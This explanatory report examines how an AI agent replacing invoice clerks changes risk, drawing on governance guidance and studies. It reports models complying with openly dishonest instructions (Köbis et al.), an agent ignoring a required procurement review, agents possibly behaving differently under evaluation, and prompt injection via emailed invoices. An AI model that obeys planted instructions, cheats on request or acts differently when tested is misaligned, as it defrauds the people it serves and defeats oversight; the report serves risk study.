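# How AI agents change the risk of a process people used to run: hesitation, error scale, correlated errors and attack surface

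## What an agent is, and the manual process used as the example

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with software tools. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text. Companies and public bodies now give agents office work that employees used to do by hand, such as answering customers, updating records and paying bills. From experience with employees doing the work, an organisation usually has some idea of what goes wrong and how much damage it does. Those risks depend on how fast people work, when they stop to ask a colleague, how their mistakes differ from person to person, and what an outsider would have to do to fool them. Any of these may change when an agent does the work, which would change the risk.

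### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent, but descriptions of an agent's parts mostly agree. The model makes the choices and outputs them as text. Instructions in ordinary language set out what the agent is for, which procedure to follow and what never to do. Memory keeps information that the model would otherwise lose between tasks, such as how the office coded a supplier's last invoice. Tools turn the model's text into actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or releasing a payment. Permissions determine which tools and records the agent's account can use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, says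 that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

The parts run in a loop. According to Anthropic's post *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or a person has to step in. Anthropic's example is a traveller who asks Claude, its model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, which the plan did not cover, the agent might pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

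A chatbot can run on the same model, but without tools it can only read the receipt, not file it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that generative AI may describe what someone should do, while an agent can attempt to do it. The risk depends on whether a person can catch a mistake before it has consequences. A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives a wrong answer to a person, who may not believe it, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake can send the money itself.

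Rule-based automation also acts without a person, and offices had it long before language models. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) classifies activities by who carries them out. An employee who registers an invoice does so manually, even if software fills in the fields. A bot that takes the invoice from an email, extracts the data and enters them by fixed rules does so automatically. Execution becomes autonomous when an agent assesses the situation, weighs the options and chooses the action. In a case nobody foresaw, an automated system with no rule to apply may have to halt or wait for a person, whereas an agent can usually produce some next step, right or wrong.

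An agent is more flexible than a rule-based script but can do worse on routine work. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at fetching mammography and breast ultrasound reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, running each twice, a week apart. The script made the right decision on 98.90% of the listed examinations and the agent on 96.49%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207, and the script cost about a sixth as much per report. The test covered only one portal, whose layout did not change, and scripts do best under those conditions. The agent also used a small, cheap model, so the results don't show the best that agents can do.

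Many systems mix the two. Established automation platforms now offer components that call an agent for a single step, such as drafting a reply or routing a message, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). An agentic workflow is any process in which one or more agents carry out steps, whether or not people also handle some of them.

### What an agent may do and how much it decides

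IMDA names two properties of an agent that are easy to confuse: action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to reach its goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows that the two can vary independently. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised in the background all day, which gives it high autonomy but a small action-space. Another agent may have many powerful tools and still ask its user for feedback as it works.

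Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to paying invoices, they would look like this:

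| Level | Role of the person | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk does the work and calls on the agent for help, such as reading a blurred scan |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the steps, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk for knowledge or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but waits for a yes before certain risky actions |
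| 5 | Observer | The agent pays, and people watch |

An approval step is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to accept or reject an action. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, so a very capable agent can sit at level 1, and a mediocre one can run at level 5 if its task is simple enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most attempts to measure autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that an organisation should remove the approval steps.

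### An office that pays invoices

The office in this example and its figures are invented. Ten clerks each handle 100 supplier invoices a day, or about one every five minutes, for a total of 1,000 a day. They pay 1% of them wrongly: the wrong amount, the wrong account, the same bill twice, or a bill the company never owed.

Every invoice goes through five steps. A clerk receives it by email and matches it to a purchase order to confirm that the company ordered the goods at that price. The clerk then checks the bank details against the supplier database, approves the invoice and pays it. This counts as a manual process, although the clerks use email and accounting software.

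The office manual lists those five steps and little else. The clerks do more. When a supplier's bank details change, they phone someone they already know at the supplier, on a number they already had, before they update the database. When an invoice matches its order but the goods look odd for the department that ordered them, they ask that department. And a clerk who remembers paying something very similar last week will hold an invoice back, even if its number is new. Each of these is a tacit check, a check that people make in practice but that no procedure records. (Plenty of real offices have made the phone call a written rule. This one has not.)

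The anthropologist Lucy Suchman documented the gap between manual and practice in 1979, when she recorded staff at work in the accounting office of a large corporation. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) sets out the official procedure in seven steps, from purchase order to paid file, and then follows a clerk and her supervisor through one overdue invoice. The invoice billed items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original order was missing, and the files showed payment for only items 3 and 8, yet the supplier said this was the last bill. After a long search, the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page and included more sales tax than item 8 could explain. A lost first page must have billed the other four items, and the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier and ask for page one.

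The seven steps include none of this detective work, and the finished file would show little of it, because the staff paid as though the record were complete and filled in the missing papers afterwards. Suchman concluded that the smooth flow of an office procedure is a result that workers bring about, not a description of their work. She offered this one episode only as suggestive, and it dates from an office of paper files. Still, anyone who copies such a process from its manual and records will miss the work that makes it run smoothly.

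Designers of agents run into the same difficulty. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working agents, includes a task that asks the model to build an agent that flags supplier invoices a person should stop and review. The task material doesn't give the rule for flagging, and the sample invoices leave out several types of fault, so the model can only learn the rule by asking a stakeholder.

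### The agent that replaces the clerks

Now the company replaces all ten clerks with an agent. The agent follows the same five steps, using one model, one set of instructions and one account with access to email, the supplier database and payments. It has no approval step, so it sits at level 5. It pays 0.5% of invoices wrongly, half the clerks' error rate, and can process up to 5,000 invoices a day, about one every 17 seconds around the clock.

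The error rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), the best models completed every invoice reconciliation in a controlled test with fixed prompts. The agent's access is also plausible. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists eight agents for accounts payable alone, one of which executes payments.

The agent described in Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* is more cautious than the one in the example. Under its own user identity, it reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, matches them to suppliers and prepares drafts. It cannot post an invoice or create a supplier record until a person approves, and it processes at most 100 emails a day, about one clerk's load in the invented office. Microsoft also notes that a company can keep the mailbox address from its suppliers, so that employees see each invoice first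 and can spot possible fraud. The six cyber security agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a standard the company in the example does not meet.

Another weakness of the agent's instructions is that somebody wrote them from the manual, which may be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example. An agent handles a $45,000 invoice using a written procedure that nobody has updated to match current policy, which requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The agent's database query returns a field marking the supplier as requiring that review. The procedure does not mention the field for invoices under $50,000, so the agent ignores it and clears the supplier to proceed. We can't know whether an experienced clerk would have noticed the field, but a clerk might at least have heard about the new policy from a colleague.

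### Risk, controls and the error rate

Risk means the likelihood of a loss together with its severity. IMDA defines it the same way, with "impact" for severity. For a process with many cases, a first estimate is:

expected loss per day = cases per day × error rate × average loss per wrong case

A control is anything that lowers the likelihood or severity of a loss. The Canadian guide describes tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions as a preventive control, because they make an unsafe action less likely. It also calls for recoverability, the ability to pause an agent and undo what it did, which reduces the damage. Tacit checks are controls too, but they are unrecorded, so an auditor who takes the list of controls from the manual will miss them. These checks have still been reducing errors, and the clerks' 1% is the error rate that remains after the phone calls and questions.

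The starting figures give the following daily counts.

| | Ten clerks | Agent, same volume | Agent, full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong payments a day | 10 | 5 | 25 |

At the old volume, the agent halves the number of wrong payments. Above 2,000 invoices a day, it makes more wrong payments than the clerks did at the old volume, and at 5,000 it makes two and a half times as many. Fifty clerks would have made 50 mistakes on those 5,000 invoices, which is a fair comparison if people would otherwise have paid the extra invoices at the same error rate, but not if the company took on the extra work only because the agent made it cheap.

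Even at 1,000 invoices a day, the number of errors is only part of the estimate. An error rate counts a bill overpaid by a few dollars the same as the year's largest invoice paid into a criminal's account. If the phone call in the manual process stopped the expensive mistakes and let the cheap ones through, the agent could make half as many errors and still lose more money if its average loss per wrong payment was more than double. The error rate also leaves out timing. It is 0.5% if five payments go wrong every day, and also if 199 days pass without errors and then all 1,000 payments go wrong in one day. A company can absorb five wrong payments a day as a running cost, but losing a whole day's payments at once might leave it unable to pay its staff.

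So a lower error rate does not show that total risk fell, because risk also depends on four things that may have changed too. The first is hesitation, a person's pause, question or refusal when a case looks wrong, whether or not a rule requires it. The agent's instructions include nothing like the phone call. The second is scale. A clerk who misunderstands a tax rule can process at most 100 invoices incorrectly a day, while the same misunderstanding in the agent's instructions can affect every invoice the rule covers until someone notices.

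An agent may also make errors more correlated, meaning that they occur together, on the same cases or at the same time, more often than they would by chance. Ten clerks tend to have different blind spots, but the agent uses a single model with a single set of instructions. The attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into a process or take something out of it, may change as well. Anyone can email an invoice to the office. A clerk reads it as a bill, but the agent may treat a sentence inside it as an instruction, and the agent's account can make payments.

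## Four views of how agents change risk

Writers on AI agents disagree about how useful a risk assessment made when clerks did the work is once an agent takes over. Some think the change is too large for the old assessment to remain usable, while others think it needs only the kind of revision that any new software would require. Some doubt that the clerks were ever a good standard, and some would keep highly autonomous agents out of certain work altogether. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

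### The old assessment no longer holds

No single author seems to make this whole argument, but different writers make parts of it. Each part concerns something the old risk assessment took for granted about people that may not be true of an agent.

People sometimes stop to check before they act. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war. Then people compared the warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The case involves a warning computer, not an agent, and the comparison may have been part of standing orders, so it is better evidence for having a human check than for the value of spontaneous doubt. But an organisation that takes people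 out of a process loses both the human check and the chance that someone will have doubts.

Speed matters because many controls depend on somebody seeing a mistake in time. IMDA warns that agents decide so quickly that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that a mistake in one step can grow in later ones. In its example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, and later steps order far too much or far too little stock. Suppose a manager in the invoice office glances over the day's payments each evening. That meant 1,000 payments with ten clerks, and it means 5,000 at the agent's full volume. The manager has no more time than before, so this control is much weaker, even though nobody removed it.

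Mistakes may also coincide more often. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the Santander AI Lab, argue in *When Not to Automate* that AI systems fail in correlated ways when conditions are new, hostile or ambiguous. They argue that people fail differently, so keeping people in a process provides a fallback. They take this from earlier literature and do not test it.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, every tool, outside data source and memory store an agent uses also widens the attack surface. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A risk assessment written for clerks may cover forged invoices and phone impostors, but it had no reason to cover prompt injection.

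The method behind the old assessment may also fail, since organisations often assess a process step by step and add up the results. The six agencies call this kind of analysis insufficient for agentic systems, where risks often come from the way the parts interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system direct and inform one another. IMDA adds that several agents working together can behave in ways that tests of each one would not predict, though this doesn't apply to the office, which has only one agent. The office could still have the problem that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe, where each step is safe enough to automate alone but the process as a whole loses its manual fallback.

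These are all good reasons to reopen entries in the old assessment, but parts of it still hold. The invoice amounts, the criminals who want the money and the cost of paying a bill twice are the same whether a clerk or an agent makes the payment. The estimates of likelihood are now the least reliable part, because the company based them on watching clerks.

### The risks are familiar

The opposing view is that an agent's risks come from its components and are already known. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, says of agents that "The risks themselves are familiar". An agent has the weaknesses of software, and because it runs on a language model, it can also make things up, leak data or obey a planted instruction. These failures can now appear in planning and tool use as well. A model that would have invented a fact in a chat may now call a tool that doesn't exist, or call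 the right tool with the wrong input.

After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added a part on systemic and multi-agent risks. It says researchers are still studying how far groups of agents bring risks of a different kind. It also says existing principles such as accountability and transparency still apply, but organisations have to work out what they mean in practice for agents.

IMDA proposes a conventional assessment of likelihood and impact, which is enough to show that the invoice agent is risky. The agent scores badly on impact because it makes payments, which IMDA gives as an example of work that needs a high degree of accuracy. It can also change records as well as read them, and a payment to a stranger's account may be hard to get back. On likelihood, the agent is more predictable because it follows a written procedure, but it also reads email from anyone. However, none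 of the factors IMDA lists for this step covers what the clerks did that the agent won't do, so an assessor could finish the exercise without learning about the phone call.

IMDA includes a case in which Dayos, a business software firm, applied this kind of assessment to an agent it built to handle internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, the firm scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent makes a diagnosis and an engineer has to approve the fix. The firm put the last 10%, which includes security changes, in the highest risk tier. The account is the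 firm's own, but it shows that a company can sort an agent's work with questions that risk managers have long used.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but they argue more broadly in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control it with methods other fields have already developed. They take two methods from system safety, circuit breakers, which stop an operation when it crosses a set threshold, and fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They also use the cyber security rule of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access its task requires, and the idea of making actions reversible, which comes from the study of how people use computers.

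All of these would work in the invoice office, even if nobody understood why the model made a particular mistake. The payment software could stop when the day's total passes a limit. The agent's account could have read-only access to suppliers' bank details, and every payment could wait a day before it leaves the bank.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that governments already regulate most high-risk sectors whether or not a company uses AI, and that aviation has held AI to its existing safety standards. They expect much of the pressure to control AI to come from the market, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That pressure depends on who bears the loss. A company has more reason to fix an agent when a wrong payment loses the company money than when the loss falls on a supplier who waits months to be paid. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general point,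 and want regulation where companies can push the losses from poor safety onto others. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that regulators designed their tools for older, predictive systems, so they will need new tools to enforce even existing laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, call it an "ever-present temptation" to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end. They say this raises safety risks because people can see and control less of what happens. The decision to replace all ten clerks at once fits that description, so their view does not support the office as it stands. They also do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect the approver to become a rubber stamp.

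Kapoor and Narayanan don't think error rates are enough either. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they co-wrote a paper with others that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The office's 0.5% measures accuracy, so the company can't tell from it whether the agent would treat the same invoice the same way tomorrow.

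The weak point of this view may be that people don't always use the remedies they have. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society can become more resilient to AI without extraordinary measures, but they also have to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. A company that gives work to an agent to save money may be reluctant to invest in it for similar reasons.

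### Guidance that supports both

The six cyber security agencies support both of these views in their May 2026 guidance. They write that governance mechanisms designed for human actors "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents". They also tell organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT.

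There is no contradiction, because a framework provides principles and an assessment applies them to one process. For example, an office might check a clerk's right to make payments only at the morning login and rely on the clerk's good sense for the rest of the day. The agencies warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit the outdated approval later, so they advise a new check before every privileged action. The principle of controlling access applies to both the clerk and the agent, but a single check at login is not enough for the agent.

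The agencies are more cautious than IMDA or Narayanan and Kapoor about using agents before security practices, testing methods and standards mature. Until then, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to put containing and reversing mistakes ahead of efficiency, and to limit agents to low-risk tasks, a limit the office exceeds. They also suggest simplifying or dropping a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent.

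### The clerks are a poor standard

Clerks provide useful checks, such as phoning suppliers and remembering last week's bills. But they also get tired, are lenient with suppliers they like, pay convincing impostors, and occasionally steal. If a well-tested agent has fewer of these failings, total risk can fall even though some of the checks disappear.

The general argument predates agents built on language models. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make it in their book *Noise* (2021), where noise means unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, whether by different people or by one person at different times. They argue that organisations have far more noise than they realise, and that rules and algorithms are less noisy than people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made a related claim in the title of a 2019 newspaper article, "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix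 Than Biased People".

CIPL's *Agentic AI* (2025) applies the argument to agents. CIPL, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, is a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, some of which sell agents. CIPL says that with proper guardrails, agents can reduce human error, variability and even misconduct, because they apply the same logic to every case. Its examples include an SAP product that finds errors in invoices and a Castellum.ai agent that checks customers' identities. If a proof of address appears altered, the Castellum agent asks whoever supplied it to explain. Here a developer has built in the sort of pause that people worry about losing. But CIPL offers these examples as illustrations and does not compare their results with those of employees.

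Some support comes from critics of agents. Mitchell and colleagues grant that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent in ways that do not affect an agent. Whether a clerk makes the phone call, for example, depends on who is at the desk and how busy they are. The company could instead have its payment software block any payment to a changed bank account until someone has confirmed the change. The block would work just as well late on a Friday afternoon, but it would also work for clerks. An agent with the new rule should therefore be compared with clerks who have it too, so that the rule's benefit is not credited to the agent.

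The case against human inconsistency also may not fully carry over from algorithms to agents. A scoring formula always gives the same answer for the same figures, but a language model may not. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found such models highly inconsistent, and the six agencies say that an agent can take different actions in response to identical prompts. Consistency also has drawbacks, because treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help.

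If the office's 0.5% came from a test, it would be weaker evidence than the clerks' 1%, which came from real invoices. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes of wording and capture only part of real conditions. The solution would be to measure the agent and the clerks on the same live work, including cases where someone is trying to cheat. A company that did so and found the agent better would have a strong argument, and the general virtues of clerks would not refute it.

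### Some work should stay with people

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out fully autonomous agents, but they define the term narrowly. They rank systems in five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the fourth, it decides which available functions to use, when to use them, and whether to continue. They call an agent fully autonomous only at the fifth level, where the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. The office's agent chooses among tools that somebody gave it, so it belongs at the fourth level, even though no person approves its payments.

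They draw the line there because developers have more control when they decide which code an agent can use. Developers can then, for instance, block the agent from contacting outsiders, whereas an agent that writes its own code might open a breach that no developer foresaw. They accept that semi-autonomous agents, which fall below that line, can be worth having, but they hold that risk grows with every bit of control people give up. In an example close to office work, an agent given access to a bank account to buy things for someone could also empty the account. At the start of 2025, they wrote that technology companies were still holding back agents that make purchases on their own. By October, CIPL was describing Agent Pay, a Mastercard programme for payments through agents.

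For evidence, they collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys and news articles, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how each value would fare as autonomy rises. They concluded that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. This is a judgement they reasoned out, without counting accidents. They mention the counterargument that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality, and reply that people should always keep some control. The paper doesn't estimate how much error that control would let through, which matters to anyone who thinks the clerks are a poor standard.

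Rodríguez Arias and colleagues sort the work by role instead of by type of agent. They want an organisation to decide whether to automate a role before it commits to a system. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role then gets four risk scores between 0 and 1, for lost tacit knowledge, lost resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust and morale. Each has to be below 0.70, and their weighted average below 0.60. The authors work through four invented profiles of office roles:

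| Role | Deciding score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | Weighted average, 0.10 | Automate |
| Incident triage | Resilience, 0.82 | Keep with people |
| Coaching by managers | Trust and morale, 0.83 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Architecture review | Tacit knowledge, 0.80 | Keep with people |

So a paper that aims to protect human roles easily clears invoice entry for automation. But entering invoices is only a small part of what the office's agent does. Invoice entry's score of 0.00 for tacit knowledge also depends on an analyst's answers to questions such as how much expert judgment the role requires, how often exceptions arise and how well the work is documented. An analyst who answered them from the office manual, which leaves out the tacit checks, would probably give the clerks a very low score too.

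The same paper has another measure that treats the office less kindly. To see how much of a process has gone to machines, the authors calculate

automation density = minutes spent on automated steps ÷ minutes spent on all steps

and issue a warning at 0.80 or above, unless regulation requires a person in at least one step. The agent handles all five steps, so the density is 1.00. Suppose the company gave one step back to a clerk, and that this step used to take one of the five minutes per invoice. The density would fall to 0.80, which still triggers the warning. The company would have to leave a little more than a minute's work with people.

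These thresholds are a proposal. The Santander researchers agreed on the weights among themselves, and they say a study against real automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. They have not measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same scores. They also warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made based on cost.

### Where the views part

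Evidence can help resolve much of the disagreement. If agents stop when they should, the clerks' hesitation is no longer a strong reason to keep the clerks. If agents carry on, that hesitation was a protection the company never knew it had, and the old estimate leaves it out. It also matters how far an error spreads before someone notices it, and whether errors cluster on the same cases or the same day. People who regard the clerks as a poor standard have the better case if agents' errors turn out to be rare, scattered and quickly noticed.

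It is harder to judge what attackers gain from averages, since an attacker looks for the one weakness that works. Both the clerks and the agent can be fooled, so the comparison has to include how much an attacker would get by fooling each. It also matters whether an approval step repairs the loss. The familiar methods may be enough if people catch the agent's mistakes when it asks them to approve a payment, but if they mostly click yes, there is more reason to keep the work away from the agent.

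The views also differ on whether the company should start its assessment by correcting the clerks' list of risks, by examining the process as the agent will run it, or by asking whether the agent should do the work at all.

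## Whether agents stop where people would hesitate

A clerk in the invoice office may hesitate for different reasons. One is doubt about the facts, as when a supplier's bank details have changed or an invoice closely resembles one the clerk paid last week. Another is doubt about the instruction. If a manager writes "pay Hartley today" and two suppliers have that name, the clerk has to ask which one. A third is moral reluctance. If the manager wants to pay a friend's firm for work it never did, the request is clear, but the clerk may still refuse.

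An agent needs a different ability for each kind of hesitation. To doubt the facts, it has to compare an invoice with something else, such as an older record, and treat a mismatch as a reason to stop. To doubt an instruction, it has to notice a gap or contradiction instead of guessing what was meant. To hesitate on moral grounds, it has to put something above the wishes of whoever gives the orders. An agent may be good at one and bad at another, so a single score for stopping can hide these differences.

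### What people's hesitation prevents

In a hospital, a drug order passes through several people before it reaches the patient, so researchers can count how often one of them catches another's mistake. Leape, Bates and colleagues did this for 11 wards in two Boston hospitals over six months in 1993 (*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, 1995). Those wards admitted 4,031 adults (companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, 1995). Trained nurses visited each ward at least once a day, asked the staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. Interviewers from the same profession then questioned everyone who knew about an incident. The researchers counted only errors that injured a patient or could have done so, and found 334. Staff intercepted 91, or 27%.

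| Where the error happened | Errors | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy out and verify the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses intercepted 55 of the 63 ordering errors and pharmacists the other eight. They stopped 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered. But people caught almost none of the mistakes nurses made in giving drugs, probably because the nurse was the last person in the process. In the invoice office, one clerk takes an invoice through all five steps, so there is no later person to catch a mistake there either. But when the clerk phones the supplier or asks another department a question, a second person gets involved before the money leaves.

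These numbers reflect more than spontaneous doubt, because checking orders is part of a nurse's job. The paper also doesn't report how often staff questioned correct orders. Doctors wrote most of the faulty orders by hand, so the shares may be different in a hospital today.

People miss errors too. Nurses in the same study stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes a worse record for 60 errors with cancer drugs given by injection or infusion. Doctors made 25 of those errors while prescribing or copying out an order, and all 25 times the drug reached the patient. Staff learned of the mistake from a bad reaction, or somebody noticed it later. Perhaps nothing about the orders looked wrong to the people who handled them next, so nothing prompted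 them to doubt the facts.

British bank staff do similar work for customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to send money. Under the Banking Protocol, banks train staff to recognise signs that a customer at the counter or on the phone may be falling for a scam. Staff then alert the local police, who intervene and investigate. UK Finance (2023), the banks' trade body and one of the scheme's developers, puts the fraud prevented at £55.5 million in 2022 and £258.2 million since the launch in 2016. *Finance industry and police team up to stop over £45 million* (UK Finance, 2021) reports more than 7,800 emergency calls in 2020, which saved customers an average of £5,749 each.

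In these cases the account holder wants to make the payment. A check limited to whether the customer authorised it would let the money go, but a member of staff stops it because the story seems odd. The office's agent is in a similar position when a fraudster sends new bank details from a genuine supplier's hacked mailbox, because the request comes from the right address.

The figures are the industry's own, and they assume that the customer would have lost every pound that staff stopped. They don't show how often staff alarmed someone whose payment was genuine. The scheme's reach is also limited, because someone who pays through an app at home doesn't meet a teller. The scheme prevented £54.7 million of fraudulent branch transfers in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, while victims lost £459.7 million that year to frauds in which they made the payment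 themselves.

### Openly dishonest instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on moral reluctance that gave people and language models the same instructions. In the task, someone sees the result of a die roll in private and reports it for pay, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six, ten times in a row. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report for them. Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn a bonus by following their instructions. The machine agents were language models, at first GPT-4.

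A second version used taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. To cheat fully was to declare nothing. A summary from the institute that led the research, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives the rates at which agents carried out instructions to cheat as much as possible:

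| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Taxes | 26% | 61% |

People and models both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain why people refused dishonest ones more often. The wording of the instructions doesn't explain it either. When Köbis and colleagues gave people the instructions written for machines, and machines the ones written for people, without telling either, many people still refused and the models still complied. The researchers also tried four models on the die-roll instructions. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time.

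Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a person who cheats for someone else has to live with having done it, and a model doesn't. That seems plausible, but the gap may be a different size in an office. The models tested are now old. The human agents risked a few cents by refusing a stranger, whereas a clerk who refuses a manager may risk their job, so clerks could well be more obedient than these volunteers. And few managers would ask someone to cheat so plainly.

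People may not need to tell an agent explicitly to break a rule. In earlier experiments by the same team, 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they could instead set a dial on a machine anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The manager of the invoice office might tell the agent to hold on to cash for as long as possible, and never mention paying suppliers late. A clerk given that instruction would have to decide personally to break the payment terms, and some clerks would object.

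### Ordinary tasks that an agent should decline

In most cases that make a clerk hesitate, the person giving the order is honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested agents on well-meant tasks that had something wrong with them. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in only one thing, which may be the request, the records or the tools, and an agent should carry out one and decline the other. In the invoice office, both tasks might request the same payment, but the account number on the invoice would match the supplier database in only one of them.

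An agent gets a pair right only if it gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that guesses blindly can expect at most 25%. To decline a task, the agent has to refuse openly or ask a question. If the task would change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, the agent must also not make the change. Stopping halfway without saying anything counts as a failure, because the user learns nothing from it. Software checks the actions, and another language model, GPT-5.4, judges the replies.

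Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. Thirteen models scored below 50%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined.

The pairs fall into eight types of problem. The percentages in the table are averages over the 17 models, calculated from the published scores. The invoice examples are invented.

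| Problem | In the invoice office | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | A request to pay a new supplier gives no account number | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | Two suppliers are called Hartley | 39% |
| Contradictory request | Pay in full today, but pay nothing until the goods arrive | 33% |
| High stakes | One request would send out most of the company's cash | 36% |
| Missing tool | The agent has no way to look up purchase orders | 67% |
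| Failing tool | The supplier database returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Invoice and database give different account numbers | 28% |
| Risk discovered midway | The payment would empty the account that pays wages | 55% |

The agents did best when they lacked a tool and worst when two pieces of evidence disagreed. Contradictory requests, which raise doubt about the instruction, were the next hardest. The clerks' tacit checks deal with conflicting evidence. A clerk who calls about new bank details or remembers a similar bill from last week has noticed two things that don't fit together.

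Whether a model completed a task was nearly unrelated to whether it declined the paired task that it should not do. Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two within each model, where 1 would mean that they always go together and 0 that they are unrelated. The average was −0.10. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about the same share of the tasks they should have done, but Pro correctly declined about 21 percentage points more of the tasks it should not have done. So the company can't infer from the agent's 0.5% error rate that it also stops when it should.

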